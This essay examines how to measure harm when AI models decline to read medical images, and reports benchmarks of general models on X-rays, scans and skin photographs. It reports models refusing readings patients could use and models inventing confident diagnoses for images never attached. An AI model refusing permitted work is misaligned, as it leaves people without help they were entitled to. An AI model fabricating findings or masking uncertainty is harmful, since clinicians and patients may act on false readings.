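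Refusals can overlap with other safeguards. A model might refuse to read a patient's X-ray when a separate filter would have blocked the answer anyway. She would have had a reading only if both safeguards had been removed, so neither harmed her by itself. A developer that tested its safeguards by switching them off one at a time could therefore find each of them harmless.

(If the model declines and a volunteer radiologist reads the film correctly that evening, there is no puzzle. The patient has lost a few hours, and the refusal did little harm.)

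Hanna replies that an event can be harmful in one respect without being harmful overall. The heart attack is harmful in that it belongs to a group of events that together deprive Batman of the rest of his life. Likewise, the refusal and the filter together deprive the patient of a reading, so it makes sense to assess a developer's restrictions as a set.

In a harder case, Bobby Knight flies into a rage at a philosopher called Phil but, using what he learned in anger management, chokes him instead of dismembering him. The account implies that the choking benefited Phil. Hanna avoids this result for free acts by comparing Phil's situation with one in which Knight doesn't try to hurt him at all. By similar reasoning, a developer could not excuse a ban on reading X-rays by saying that it would otherwise have banned all medical questions.

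The unrevised comparison is still the right one for some purposes. If the clinical officer would have made the same mistakes as the model, relying on the model leaves patients no worse off, whoever is to blame for those mistakes.

### Harm measured against a default action

In all these cases the verdict depends on which alternative one compares with. Thieme, in *The Question-Centered Account of Harm and Benefit*, argues that the account goes wrong by judging every act by the same criterion, and that the comparison should focus on the alternatives relevant to the question at hand. Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, give a mathematical definition in which whoever asks about harm has to name the alternative, called the default action. When there is a finite list of possible outcomes, the harm is:

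$$h(a,x,y;M)=\sum_{y^*}P(Y_{\bar a}=y^*\mid a,x,y;M)\,\max\{0,\;U(\bar a,x,y^*)-U(a,x,y)\}$$

| Symbol | Meaning | In the woman's case |
|---|---|---|
| $a$ | The action taken | The model declines |
| $\bar a$ | The default action | The model gives a reading |
| $x$ | Circumstances that the action cannot change | Her age, her symptoms, the film, the clinic |
| $y$ | The outcome that followed | Severe pneumonia |
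| $Y_{\bar a}=y^*$ | The default action would have led to outcome $y^*$ | For example, recovery at home |
| $P(\ldots)$ | The probability of that, given what actually happened | How likely it is that a reading would have led to recovery |
| $U$ | Utility, a number for how good things are for the patient | 1 for recovery, 0 for no recovery |
| $M$ | A causal model: equations for how outcomes depend on actions, circumstances and chance | How films, readings and treatment affect recovery |

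For each outcome that the default action might have led to, the formula multiplies the amount by which the patient would have been better off by the outcome's probability, then adds the results. The "max" replaces any negative amount with zero, so outcomes worse than what happened do not cancel the losses. If the woman did not recover, and there is a 50% chance that she would have recovered with a reading, the harm is 0.5 × (1 − 0) = 0.5. Benefit has the same formula with the subtraction reversed.

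An action's expected harm is the average of $h$ over the outcomes it might lead to. Richens and colleagues prove that expected benefit minus expected harm equals the action's expected utility minus the default's.

Harm can be measured by comparing the outcome of a model's action with the outcome of a default action. If the default is to refuse, a refusal never counts as harm because the two outcomes are the same, even when patients die of conditions a reading would have caught. A wrong reading can still count as harm. If the default is to answer, a refusal can count as harm but a wrong reading can't.

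Richens and colleagues don't see this as a flaw. They write that an action is trivially harmless compared with itself, and that calling it the default does not make it right. They offer no general method for choosing a default, but they give examples. A doctor who fails in a duty to treat a patient should be compared with one who treats, so the failure can be a harm. A bystander with no duty of care should be compared with one who does nothing, so walking past is a failure to benefit, though it may still be reprehensible. Like the doctor's failure to treat, a golf shop clerk's refusal to hand over clubs that a customer has already paid for can be a harm.

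A general model doesn't fit neatly into either role. A hospital that buys ChatGPT for Healthcare accepts terms that forbid using it to read medical images, so the hospital has no more claim to a reading than Robin has to the golf clubs. But a nurse whose ordinary chatbot has read every previous X-ray has at least come to expect an answer.

### A default level of well-being

*A Causal Analysis of Harm* (Beckers, Chockler and Halpern, 2022) uses a default utility, a level of well-being below which an outcome can count as harm. An act harms someone if that act, rather than some alternative, caused an outcome below this level instead of a better one. The paper's test of causation allows other facts to be held fixed as they actually were. With the overlapping safeguards, the filter in fact blocked nothing, and if that is held fixed, the refusal caused the patient to go without a reading.

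Beckers and colleagues give the example of a system that reads brain MRI scans more accurately overall than human readers, but misses an operable tumour in a patient who then dies. The family points out that a human would probably have caught it. The hospital answers that using the system was the best policy, so the only fair comparison is with outcomes possible under that policy. Beckers and colleagues treat this as a disagreement about the default. Their definition makes the disagreement explicit but does not settle it.

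Custom can set the default for judging whether not helping counts as harm. In the United States, where waiters depend on tips, it seems natural to say that a customer who leaves no tip harms the waiter. In much of Europe, it doesn't. If that is right, the default for X-rays may already be moving towards AI models reading them, since most general models now do.

Custom is an awkward baseline for judging harm where specialists are scarce. If harm is measured against the outcome that patients in a district usually get, then the worse the usual care, the harder it is for a refusal to count as harm. The patients with the most to gain from a reading would have the weakest complaint about not getting one. Measuring against the outcome of a competent reading avoids this problem, but it makes almost everyone who could have supplied such a reading a possible cause of harm.

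Each group criticises the other's choice of default action. Beckers and colleagues describe a doctor who follows the guidelines and prescribes a drug that causes a rare, severe allergic reaction. The obvious default is to follow the guidelines, so under the Richens definition the doctor would have done no harm. Richens and colleagues reply that the natural comparison here is with no treatment, and that by this comparison the doctor did harm.

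They also argue that using a default utility makes too many acts count as harm. In their example, Eve robs Bob, but would not have dared to if Alice had given Bob one of her golf clubs. For the robbery to count as harm, the default has to be higher than Bob's well-being after it. But then Alice also harmed Bob by keeping her clubs. In the same way, if the default is high enough for a doctor's careless discharge of a patient to count as harm, then the refusal of any model that could have prevented the discharge also counts as harm.

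### One hundred patients

Suppose that 100 patients have a chest X-ray. If a model reads the films, 70 recover, and if it declines, 60 do. Declining therefore means 10 fewer recoveries overall, but it may change the outcome for many more than 10 patients. Some might recover only if the model declines, because a wrong reading would lead to the wrong treatment.

The number who would recover either way can't be more than 60. It can't be less than 30 either, because 70 and 60 add up to 130, and there are only 100 patients. Those limits fix the rest:

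| Patients who would recover | Greatest overlap | Least overlap |
|---|---|---|
| With or without a reading | 60 | 30 |
| Only with a reading | 10 | 40 |
| Only without a reading | 0 | 30 |
| In neither case | 30 | 0 |

So withholding readings makes between 10 and 40 people worse off and between 0 and 30 better off, and the number worse off is always 10 higher. For one of the 40 patients who did not recover without a reading, the chance that a reading would have saved them is between 25% and 100%.

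A randomised trial of any size can't narrow this down. It gives readings to one group and withholds them from another, so it measures only the 70% and the 60%. Counting the people in each row of the table would require seeing each patient both with and without a reading. Statisticians call such a quantity "not identifiable", meaning that different values of it fit the same data equally well. *Counterfactual Harm* (Sawant and Stensrud, 2025) makes this a central criticism of definitions like that of Richens and colleagues.

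Extra information about patients can narrow the limits. Imagine that half of the 100 patients have a visible abnormality, and that 30 of these 50 recover with a reading and 15 without. Of the other 50, 40 recover with a reading and 45 without. The totals are still 70 and 60, but calculating the limits for each half and adding them shows that withholding the reading makes between 15 and 35 people worse off and between 5 and 25 better off. Sawant and Stensrud accept that patient characteristics can narrow the limits in this way when there are only two outcomes, but they may not narrow them to a single number.

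Researchers can also narrow the limits by making assumptions. One is that a reading never makes anyone worse off, which would make the first column of the table correct. This is hard to believe for chest films, given the needless chest drain in the South African trauma study. A milder assumption is that patients who do well with a reading also tend to do well without one, because they are healthier. This is plausible and would rule out the most extreme overlaps, but no trial can test it.

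The uncertainty matters most to someone who thinks harm should count for more than an equal benefit. Richens and colleagues give harm this extra weight by subtracting λ times its amount from expected utility. With λ = 1, it takes two units of benefit to justify one unit of harm.

In the right-hand column of the table, whether the model should answer depends on which option is the default, even though the patients and the readings stay the same. If withholding is the default, giving readings scores 70 recoveries minus a penalty of 30 for the patients the readings harm, which is 40. Withholding scores 60, so the model should stay silent. If answering is the default, giving readings scores 70 and withholding scores 60 minus a penalty of 40, which is 20, so the model should answer. In the left-hand column, where readings harm nobody, the model should answer under either default.

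### Rankings that go in a circle

Many illnesses have outcomes between recovery and no recovery. Sawant and Stensrud show that in these cases, counting how many people an option harms can produce contradictory advice. Their hypothetical example has three options for people with latent tuberculosis, an infection that has not yet made them ill, and six possible outcomes ranked from 1 (death within a year) to 6 (cured without side effects).

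| Option | Result for some patients | Result for the rest |
|---|---|---|
| No treatment | 1/6 die (rank 1) | 5/6 still have latent tuberculosis (rank 4) |
| Strong antibiotics | 1/2 get extensively drug-resistant tuberculosis (rank 2) | 1/2 are cured with side effects (rank 5) |
| Weak antibiotics | 5/6 get multidrug-resistant tuberculosis (rank 3) | 1/6 are cured without side effects (rank 6) |

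Compared with no treatment, strong antibiotics leave between 1/2 and 2/3 of patients better off and the rest worse off. A doctor who wants to help at least as many people as they harm should therefore switch to them. Weak antibiotics have the same advantage over strong ones, so the doctor should switch again. But between 2/3 and 5/6 of patients would do better with no treatment than with weak antibiotics, even though each switch met the doctor's standard.

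The circle appears because a headcount gives every improvement the same weight, so avoiding death counts for no more than avoiding nausea. It could also appear with X-rays, because a model can diagnose, decline, or describe the film without a diagnosis, and the outcomes range from full recovery to an unnecessary chest drain to death. In the 100-patient example, patients either recover or don't, so the circle can't appear.

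Sawant and Stensrud built the example to show the problem as clearly as possible. It is a stronger objection to counting the people harmed than to the formula of Richens and colleagues, which measures the size of each loss. If the default action stays fixed, that formula also gives each option a single score, so the options cannot be ranked in a circle. Both approaches face the problem of identifying harm from a trial.

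### Comparing averages instead

Sawant and Stensrud recommend comparing average outcomes. By this definition, withholding readings is harmful if patients without them have lower average utility than patients with them. A trial can measure both averages, and once everyone agrees on the utilities, the averages give a consistent ranking of the options. In the 100-patient example, the harm is a loss of 10 recoveries.

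Agreeing on the utilities is the difficult part. If the six tuberculosis outcomes are worth 0, 3, 4, 5, 9 and 10, strong antibiotics come first and no treatment comes last. If they are worth 0, 1, 5, 8, 9 and 10, the order is reversed. Both scales rank the outcomes the same way, and they differ mainly in how much they penalize living with latent or drug-resistant tuberculosis.

Average survival rates also don't show who gains and who loses. Richens and colleagues imagine a disease that kills half of untreated patients. One treatment cures 60% of patients and does nothing for the others, half of whom survive anyway. A second treatment cures 80% and kills 20% through an allergic reaction. Both have a survival rate of 80%, but the second kills some people who would have lived without it, 10% of all patients if the allergy is unrelated to natural resistance to the disease. Richens and colleagues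 say that doctors consistently prefer the first.

A patient choosing in advance may not share that preference, because nobody knows beforehand who is allergic and the chance of survival is 80% either way. Similarly, if nothing distinguishes the 100 patients with chest films in advance, each has a 70% chance of recovery with a reading and 60% without, whichever column of the table is correct.

A doctor could not distinguish the two treatments from trial results alone. The 10% figure comes from knowing how the second treatment kills, which a doctor might learn from the patients' records. Records can also show some of the harm from wrong readings, such as an unnecessary chest drain. They are much less likely to show that a reading would have saved a patient, because the notes will usually record only a death from pneumonia.

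## How accurately general models read X-rays and scans

On one set of very difficult X-rays and scans, the best general model now correctly identifies the disease almost as often as radiologists do. Results on ordinary X-rays are much less consistent, and models can answer many test questions correctly without seeing the image.

### Radiology's Last Exam

*Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)* (Datta, Buchireddygari and colleagues, 2025) compared general models with radiologists on 50 cases. Radiologists and trainees at several institutions submitted the images, and two experienced radiologists chose 13 X-rays, 24 CT scans and 13 MRI scans. Each case was a single image with one clear diagnosis, shown without any information about the patient. Each answer had to be as specific a diagnosis as possible, and earned one point if it was right and half a point if it was partly right.

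The researchers tested five models through their public websites in August 2025, running each model three times.

| Reader | All 50 cases | 13 X-rays |
|---|---|---|
| Radiologists (average of four) | 83% | 89% |
| Radiology trainees (average of four) | 45% | 53% |
| GPT-5 | 30% | 31% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 29% | 22% |
| OpenAI o3 | 23% | 22% |
| Grok-4 | 12% | 8% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 1% | 3% |

GPT-5 sometimes missed abnormalities and sometimes reported ones that weren't there. On one X-ray, it overlooked a swelling where the left ureter enters the bladder, reported cysts in both kidneys although they were normal, and diagnosed an inherited disease from those cysts. On a chest film, it described over-inflated lungs and a narrow heart but concluded that the film was normal. Its score through the API rose only from 25% at the lowest reasoning setting to 26% at the highest, which took six times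 as long.

These percentages are a poor measure of everyday accuracy, because the researchers picked cases that separate experts from novices. A model that fails to recognise a rare malformation might still recognise a broken wrist.

Three months later, Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored 51% on the same test in a single run through Google's website and averaged 57% over three runs through the API, according to Datta and colleagues' *Gemini 3.0 Pro Surpasses Radiology Trainees on Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)*.

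Gemini 3 Pro may not have surpassed the trainees, despite what the title suggests. The first paper reports that the trainees scored 45% overall, but 53% on X-rays, 57% on CT and 58% on MRI, which would average 56% across the 50 cases. If the breakdown is right, Gemini 3 Pro roughly equalled the trainees. Either way, the best model's score had almost doubled since August.

### Knowing when a reading is wrong

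The first version of the test required models to leave out any statement of uncertainty. In version 2.0, released in 2026, readers rate their confidence in each diagnosis from 0 to 4 and may answer "I don't know". The Decoder's *AI chatbots reading X-rays can be dangerously confident even when they're wrong* reports results for 16 models and a panel of radiologists on 200 cases.

| Index | What it measures | Best model |
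|---|---|---|
| RadLE-C (confidence) | Points for right answers minus points for wrong ones, with more at stake when confidence is high | Claude Fable 5 |
| RadLE-A (accuracy) | How many of the 200 diagnoses are right | Gemini 3 Pro |
| RadLE-H (handover) | How reliable the model's own answers are, how many cases it handles alone, and how well it passes uncertain cases to a specialist | Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 |

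The confidence index is the main score. A right answer given with high confidence earns 10 points, a wrong one given with high confidence loses 10, and "I don't know" scores zero, so the maximum for the 200 cases is 2,000. Suppose two readers each get 120 cases right with full confidence. The first is equally confident about the other 80 but gets them all wrong, and scores 1,200 − 800 = 400. The second answers "I don't know" to 40 of those 80 and gets the other 40 wrong with full confidence, and scores 1,200 − 400 = 800.

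The radiologists scored 988.7 and the best model 758. Gemini 3 Pro came close to the radiologists on accuracy alone, so much of the gap in scores seems to come from how well confidence matches correctness. The Decoder reports that several models would have scored much better by answering "I don't know" more often. The tendency to answer too often was worst among medical models and models with downloadable weights, which attempted nearly every case.

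Confident mistakes matter more in a district hospital than in a well-staffed one, where a radiologist can look at the film and reject them. A clinical officer who asked the model because the film was puzzling may have no grounds for doubting its answer. The handover index is also based on the assumption that a specialist is available to take the uncertain cases.

Models improved quickly between the two versions. Claude Opus 4.1 answered almost nothing correctly in August 2025, and within about a year another Claude model led the main index, although the two versions used different cases. The laboratory plans to add newer models as they appear.

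### Ordinary films of bones

Sensitivity and specificity are more useful than a single accuracy figure when a clinic has to decide whether an X-ray is normal. *Performance of multimodal large language models for the detection and characterization* (2026) reports both for bone tumours. Radiologists and engineers in Türkiye took 3,746 X-rays from a public collection, used 100 to refine their prompt, and tested the models on the other 3,646. About half showed a tumour, and 228 of the tumours were malignant. The models received one view of the bone and the patient's age and sex.

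| Model | Sensitivity for any tumour | Specificity | Malignant tumours called malignant |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT 5.2 | 69% | 92% | 29% |
| MedGemma 4B (a small medical model) | 82% | 53% | 11% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 97% | 20% | 71% |
| DeepSeek-VL2 | 62% | 53% | 2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 99% | 4% | 85% |

Claude Sonnet 4.6 found nearly every tumour because it reported one on nearly every film, including 96% of the normal ones. ChatGPT 5.2 rarely raised a false alarm but missed almost a third of the tumours. It also recognised only about 66 of the 228 cancers as malignant.

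Tumours are much rarer in practice than in this collection. If 10 of every 1,000 bone films in a clinic showed a tumour, ChatGPT 5.2 would find about 7 of them and wrongly flag 83 normal films. Claude Sonnet 4.6 would find all 10 but wrongly flag about 950. Despite its 99% sensitivity, Claude would be practically useless for deciding which patients to refer to the nearest city, because the clinic would have to refer almost everyone.

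The prompt may be partly responsible. The models had to answer only "yes" or "no", without stating their confidence or describing the film first. Different wording could lead a model to raise fewer false alarms but miss more disease, or the reverse. Even so, two models given the same film and question can make opposite kinds of error, and a user would not discover this from a few trial cases with obvious disease.

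### Scans and routine hospital cases

Most tests with CT or MRI scans show the model only a few slices chosen by a radiologist. *A Bilingual Benchmark for Evaluating Diagnostic Performance of Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) measured how much this selection helps. The study used 360 teaching cases in English from a public website and 360 routine cases in Chinese from a hospital's private archive. Nearly all were CT or MRI; only eight were X-rays alone.

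Ten models listed five possible diagnoses for each case. Radiologists graded each diagnosis from 0 to 3, depending on whether it named the type of disease, the organ and the cause. A diagnosis further down the list earned less, and the best one set the score for the case. OpenAI's o3 had these averages:

| What o3 received | Teaching cases | Routine cases |
|---|---|---|
| The patient's history only | 0.48 | 0.59 |
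| History and images chosen by a radiologist | 1.14 | 0.79 |
| History and the whole scan | not tested | 0.72 |

The chosen images more than doubled o3's score on the teaching cases but raised it by only a third on the routine ones. When given images, the models from OpenAI and Google all did worse on routine cases than on teaching cases. The teaching cases were public, so some may have been in the models' training data. Routine cases can also be less clear-cut. Language doesn't seem to explain the drop, because translating the Chinese histories into English lowered the scores further.

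For the six stronger models, adding chosen images to the history improved the answer in 20% to 28% of routine cases and made it worse in 4% to 12%. An image can therefore make a model miss a diagnosis it would have reached from the symptoms alone.

All eight models that could take the scans at the full frame rate did worse with them than with the chosen images. A hospital with a CT scanner but no radiologist has nobody to choose those images. The models in this test date from 2024 and early 2025, though, and newer ones may search a scan better. This is rarely a problem for plain X-rays, which make up most of a district hospital's imaging.

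### Right answers without the image

On the radiology questions that Okonkwo and colleagues used to count refusals, Claude Fable 5 got 45.8% right on VQA-RAD and 49.2% on SLAKE. Of the MedXpertQA specialist exam questions with images that it answered, it got 80.2% right, compared with 67.2% for GPT-5.

The two lower scores probably understate Fable 5's ability, because a computer marked the answers by matching text. "Enlarged heart" would count as wrong if the answer key had "cardiomegaly". No doctors took the test, so these figures can't show how it compares with a human reader.

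The 80.2% figure has a different weakness, because a model can choose the correct answer without using the image. Exam questions often give the patient's age, symptoms and blood results along with a list of possible answers, and a model can combine these clues with information about common diseases from its training. The simplest way to detect this is to remove the image and ask the question again.

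*Mirage* (Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues, 2026) tested four leading models on six sets of image and video questions without showing them the images or videos. On average, the models kept 70% to 80% of their accuracy. The researchers then dropped every question that at least one of three models had answered correctly without the image, and rescored the models with images on the remaining questions. For MedXpertQA, this left 514 of 2,000 questions.

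| Model | With images | Without images | With images, remaining questions only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 77.8% | 37.9% | 52.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 65.9% | 49.2% | 39.1% |
| GPT-5.1 | 65.5% | 43.9% | 41.1% |

Gemini 3 Pro scored highest with images and lowest without them, so its lead over Gemini 2.5 Pro came from the images. Without the images, it kept only about half of its accuracy, well below the average Asadi and colleagues report across all six sets.

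The last column understates how well these models read images. Each question has five options, so three models guessing at random would produce at least one right answer on about 49% of the questions. The procedure therefore discards many questions that do require the image. It probably also keeps a disproportionate number whose text points towards a wrong answer. The first column overstates the models' ability for the reasons already given, and a fair figure for Gemini 3 Pro presumably lies between 52% and 78%.

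A model can beat radiologists on a test about X-rays using only patterns in the questions. Asadi and colleagues took a small language model that cannot process images and trained it on questions from ReXVQA, a large set about chest X-rays, with the images removed. On questions it had not seen, it outscored every leading image model and beat the radiologists by more than 10% on average. Outperforming radiologists on a set like this is therefore very weak evidence that a model can read X-rays, unless the researchers have also tested it without the images.

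Removing the image doesn't show which clues a model is using. In *The Illusion of Readiness*, Gu, Fu and colleagues (2025) investigated this with 175 questions from the *New England Journal of Medicine* that clinicians agreed nobody could answer from the text alone. GPT-5 got 66% right with the image and 38% without it, compared with 20% for guessing. The researchers then replaced the four wrong options with irrelevant ones from other questions. GPT-5's score fell to 20% without the image and rose to 91% with it.

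This is probably because the original wrong options were all plausible alternatives to the right answer, so the list as a whole gave a clue to it. Real patients don't come with a list of options, so a model reading their scans wouldn't have that clue. But the rise to 91% shows that GPT-5 was getting real information from the images.

Another method is to keep the question and change the image. In *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image*, Lotfinia, Ziegelmayer and colleagues (2026) asked yes-or-no questions, such as whether a chest film showed a given abnormality. When a model answered correctly, they swapped in another patient's film. The answer should have changed if only one of the two films showed the abnormality, and stayed the same otherwise.

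Five of the systems they tested accept both images and questions, and all five have downloadable weights:

- LLaVA-Med, a medical model, answered "yes" to every question, so no swap ever changed its answer.
- Mistral Small 4 changed about 14% of its correct answers when the status stayed the same and 15% when it reversed, so its changes had almost nothing to do with the abnormality.
- Google's Gemma 4 changed 22% when the status stayed the same and 54% when it reversed. It was using the film, though a perfect reader would have changed 0% and 100%.
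- Qwen3-VL and MedGemma 1.5 also used the film, with results closer to Gemma's than to Mistral's.

Ordinary accuracy can be misleading because a model can score well without seeing the images. In one group of 452 questions, every film showed the abnormality the question asked about, and a model given only the text got 91.8% right by usually answering "yes". On a balanced set of 200 cases, two radiologists got 86% and 82% right, while the AI systems got between 50% and 73%. The leading commercial models weren't in this test and may well do better.

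New exam questions give some idea of how those models do when they can't have memorised the answers. In *Construct Validity of Frontier Large Language Models on 4 Spanish Health Professions*, García-Hidalgo and Campos Pavón (2026) tested versions of GPT-5.2 and Claude 4.5 on Spain's January 2026 specialty entrance exams. The models found questions with images harder than other questions, and harder still when the images were withheld. Based on the reported odds ratios, a model that got 95% of the other questions right would get roughly 86% of the image questions right with the images and 68% without them. The images clearly helped, but the models could still get most of the score from the text alone.

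### Findings in images that nobody sent

A model can also describe an image it was never given. Asadi and colleagues wrote 200 questions that referred to a picture, such as "What type of fracture is visible in this chest X-ray?", and sent them to models with no picture attached. On average, the models described visual details without expressing doubt more than 60% of the time. When given extra instructions that researchers often add in tests, most models did so 90% to 100% of the time.

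When the researchers repeatedly asked Gemini 3 Pro to diagnose X-rays, brain scans, heart tracings, tissue slides and skin photographs that they had not provided, it named a disease more often than it answered "normal" or gave no diagnosis. Some of the invented diagnoses, such as a heart attack, would call for emergency treatment.

Models can invent a diagnosis for an image they never received, and the patient's description can determine which disease they name. For *Hearsay*, Vohra (2026) sent 11,700 requests that falsely said an image was attached. When the request described a chest X-ray of a 32-year-old Black man, GPT-5.4 diagnosed sarcoidosis in 77 of 100 attempts. Claude Opus 4.7 did so in 43, although it declined nearly all the other chest X-ray requests. Gemini 3.1 Pro almost never invented a diagnosis.

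Sarcoidosis is an inflammatory disease that can look like tuberculosis on a chest film. In the United States it is more common among Black people than white people, so the guess has some statistical basis there. In Zambia, tuberculosis would be a far more likely explanation for an abnormal film, and treating it as sarcoidosis, usually with steroids that suppress the immune system, could be dangerous. If a model relies on the same association when a real film is hard to read, its errors will be worse in Africa than tests on American patients suggest. This is conjecture, because Vohra tested only missing images.

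Most users attach the image they are asking about, but a model is more likely to invent a reading when the prompt says an image is present and it isn't. The risk is greatest where an upload can fail without the user noticing, as it might in a clinic with a weak connection or in an app that passes images to the model automatically. A health programme can easily test for this by sending its usual prompt with no image and checking whether the model describes one anyway.

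### From test images to a district hospital

None of these studies reports how accurately general models read photographs of X-ray film. The readers in the Kenyan study read such photographs well. A model might too, but glare, a tilted film or a visible light box could reduce its accuracy more than a doctor's. Even the best models make mistakes on simple pictures. In *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), a test of easy everyday tasks, errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of the models' wrong answers.

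Badly exposed films are a particular concern because a model may call them normal. Lotfinia and colleagues replaced the chest films with random visual noise. Gemma 4 declined to answer 840 times, but when it did answer whether an abnormality was present, it always answered "no", as did Qwen3-VL and MedGemma 1.5. An underexposed film still contains some information, so these results only suggest how a model might respond to one. But a clinical officer who sends a nearly black film and reads "no sign of pneumonia" could easily mistake that answer for a finding.

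Lotfinia and colleagues cite earlier single-purpose programs that had learned to recognise marks left on the image by particular scanners instead of the disease. This shortcut works in the hospital that supplied the training images but can fail in one with older machines.

The mix of diseases also differs. The chest films in ReXVQA come from four American health systems, where advanced tuberculosis is rare. Tuberculosis is harder to recognise in people with advanced HIV, who often lack the typical lung cavities. A model could do well on American chest films and still miss much of the tuberculosis in a Zambian prison, and none of the studies above would show that failure.

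Missing history will probably lower accuracy too. On the routine Chinese cases, about three-quarters of o3's score came from the history alone. Those histories were fairly detailed, with a median of 76 words. A request such as "what does this X-ray show?" leaves the model without most of that information. Missing history is the easiest of these problems to fix, since whoever examined the patient can type in the age, symptoms, HIV status and length of illness.

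Radiology's Last Exam consists of cases that challenge specialists, whereas many films in a district hospital show a plain fracture, an obvious pneumonia or nothing wrong. Models could be much more accurate on those films than 50% or 60%. They could also do poorly, as the bone tumour results show, because a test made up entirely of abnormal cases hardly measures the ability to recognise a normal film.

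### Compared with whom?

The human readers in these studies are radiologists or radiology trainees. None of the studies compares a general model with a non-specialist reader on the same films, which is the comparison that matters for most district hospitals. The Spanish exams come closest because their candidates had not yet begun specialist training, but answering exam questions is a poor test of how well someone reads films in a clinic.

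Accuracy figures from different studies are hard to compare. ChatGPT 5.2 had 69% sensitivity and 92% specificity for bone tumours, close to the 65% and 89% that Acquah and colleagues found for junior doctors reading trauma films. The similarity may well be a coincidence, because tumours and fractures are different things to look for, and half the images in the tumour collection were abnormal by design.

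General doctors would presumably score below the radiology trainees in Radiology's Last Exam, so the best current models probably name rare diseases on difficult images more often than a district hospital doctor would. That advantage may not extend to common injuries. In the South African trauma study, junior doctors noted all eight collapsed lungs, and a model that is better at rare diseases could still miss some of them.

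## How accurately general models read photographs of skin

At best, general models include the right diagnosis in a list of three for about half of skin photographs. They do much worse on cancers in dark skin, and researchers have barely tested them on skin diseases common in poor countries.

Anyone with a phone can photograph a rash and ask a model about it, without an X-ray machine or a health worker. The answer can be especially useful because many common skin diseases are cheap to treat once identified. Scabies, an infestation of mites, usually clears up with a cream or a few tablets, and most fungal infections clear up with an antifungal cream. *PASSION for Dermatology* (Gottfrois, Gröger and colleagues, 2024) reports that eczema, fungal infections, scabies and impetigo (a bacterial infection) account for up to 80% of the skin conditions seen in children in sub-Saharan Africa.

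### Photographs taken by patients

Dolphin and Knowles used photographs from SCIN, a collection of pictures that Google users in the United States took of their own skin in 2023. Of the 716 cases in the public release that three dermatologists reviewed, only 318 had photographs that all three considered good enough to judge. Dolphin and Knowles could work out which dermatologist had given which diagnosis in 78 of these cases, and those 78 were harder than average.

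In each case, the researchers compared one dermatologist's diagnoses with those of the other two, then compared each model's diagnoses with those of the same two dermatologists. The models saw only the photographs and could list as many diagnoses as the first dermatologist had, up to three.

| Agreement with the other two dermatologists | Dermatologist | Gemini 3 Flash | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | GPT-4o-mini |
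|---|---|---|---|---|
| At least one diagnosis is on either one's list | 74% | 68% | 57% | 55% |
| First diagnosis is on either one's list | 58% | 55% | 43% | 34% |
| First diagnosis is the pair's joint first choice | 29% | 29% | 22% | 17% |

Gemini 3 Flash matched the dermatologists on the strictest measure and cost less than half a US cent per case. But dermatologists agreed with each other only 29% of the time on that measure, and no laboratory test showed who was right. The scoring was also stricter than patients need. SCIN has separate categories for fungal infections of the body, groin and foot, so a model that recognised the fungus but chose the wrong category got no credit, even if the same cream would have worked.

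The models' confidence ratings were little help in spotting doubtful cases. They averaged a little over 4 out of 5 for the first diagnosis, almost regardless of how sure the dermatologists were.

Other comparisons with dermatologists give very different results depending on the cases. In *Evaluation of the Accuracy of Artificial Intelligence (AI) Models in Dermatological Diagnosis*, three older general models got 70% to 80% of 30 cases right, while 11 dermatologists averaged 65% and ranged from 43% to 90%. In *Evaluation of multimodal large language models for psoriasis diagnosis*, three dermatologists made no errors in distinguishing psoriasis from similar diseases, while ChatGPT-5, the best of four models, made some.

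### Photographs sent to hospital specialists

Jiang, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Are Multimodal LLMs Ready for Clinical Dermatology?*, used 46,405 photographs from 5,811 cases that hospital doctors had sent to dermatologists at Yale. OpenAI's GPT-4.1, released in 2025, listed the right diagnosis among its first three for 49% of a sample of SCIN cases but only 25% of a sample of the hospital cases. Of the hospital cases, 44% were classed as severe, compared with about 19% of those in the public collections. From the photographs alone, GPT-4.1 recognised only 36% of the severe cases as severe.

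Adding the referring doctor's note raised GPT-4.1's accuracy from 25% to 39%. Some of that gain came from the doctor's own diagnosis, because accuracy was 47% when the note suggested one and 32% when it didn't. But even notes that suggested no diagnosis turned about a third of the model's right answers into wrong ones, while correcting about a fifth of its wrong answers.

Typing in the patient's history does not always help a model read a photograph of skin. In Dolphin and Knowles's test, adding the patient's age, symptoms and other details made Claude Sonnet 4.6 more accurate on every measure and Gemini 3 Flash less accurate on every measure. A clinic would have to test whether the history helps the model it planned to use.

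### Cancers on dark skin

The most useful test set for comparing accuracy across skin tones is Diverse Dermatology Images (DDI), which researchers at Stanford assembled from clinic records covering 2010 to 2020, according to *A Global Atlas of Digital Dermatology to Map Innovation and Disparities* (2026). It has 656 photographs from 570 patients. A laboratory had examined tissue from every lesion, so the correct diagnosis doesn't depend on anyone's reading of the picture.

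Two dermatologists assigned the patients to groups on the Fitzpatrick scale, which runs from type I (very light skin that always burns in the sun) to type VI (deeply pigmented skin that never burns). The collection has similar numbers of photographs of types I–II, III–IV and V–VI.

Bhagwat, Wittles and colleagues (2026), in *Effect of Fitzpatrick Skin Type Prompting on Diagnostic Accuracy*, submitted all 656 photographs to the ChatGPT 5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro websites in February and March 2026. Neither model refused any of the 5,248 requests. The prompt told them to act as dermatology assistants, which may have helped prevent refusals. ChatGPT listed the right diagnosis first for 23% of the photographs and among its first three for 45%. Gemini's figures were 32% and 54%. In October 2023, GPT-4V included the right diagnosis among its first three only 21% of the time, even with a list of possible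 diagnoses to choose from.

Both models raised the possibility of cancer too often. Gemini listed cancer as a possible diagnosis for 81% of the cancers, but also for 77% of the harmless lesions. These lesions had presumably worried a doctor enough to take a sample, so false alarms may be less common with ordinary moles. But even at half the 77% rate, many people who live a day's journey from the nearest dermatologist would make the trip unnecessarily.

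To compare skin types, Bhagwat and colleagues gave each answer 3 points if the right diagnosis came first, 2 if it came second, 1 if it came third and 0 if it was missing. For the cancers, the average scores were:

| Skin type | Cancers | ChatGPT 5.2 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| I–II | 49 | 1.37 | 2.10 |
| III–IV | 74 | 1.45 | 2.09 |
| V–VI | 48 | 0.69 | 0.65 |

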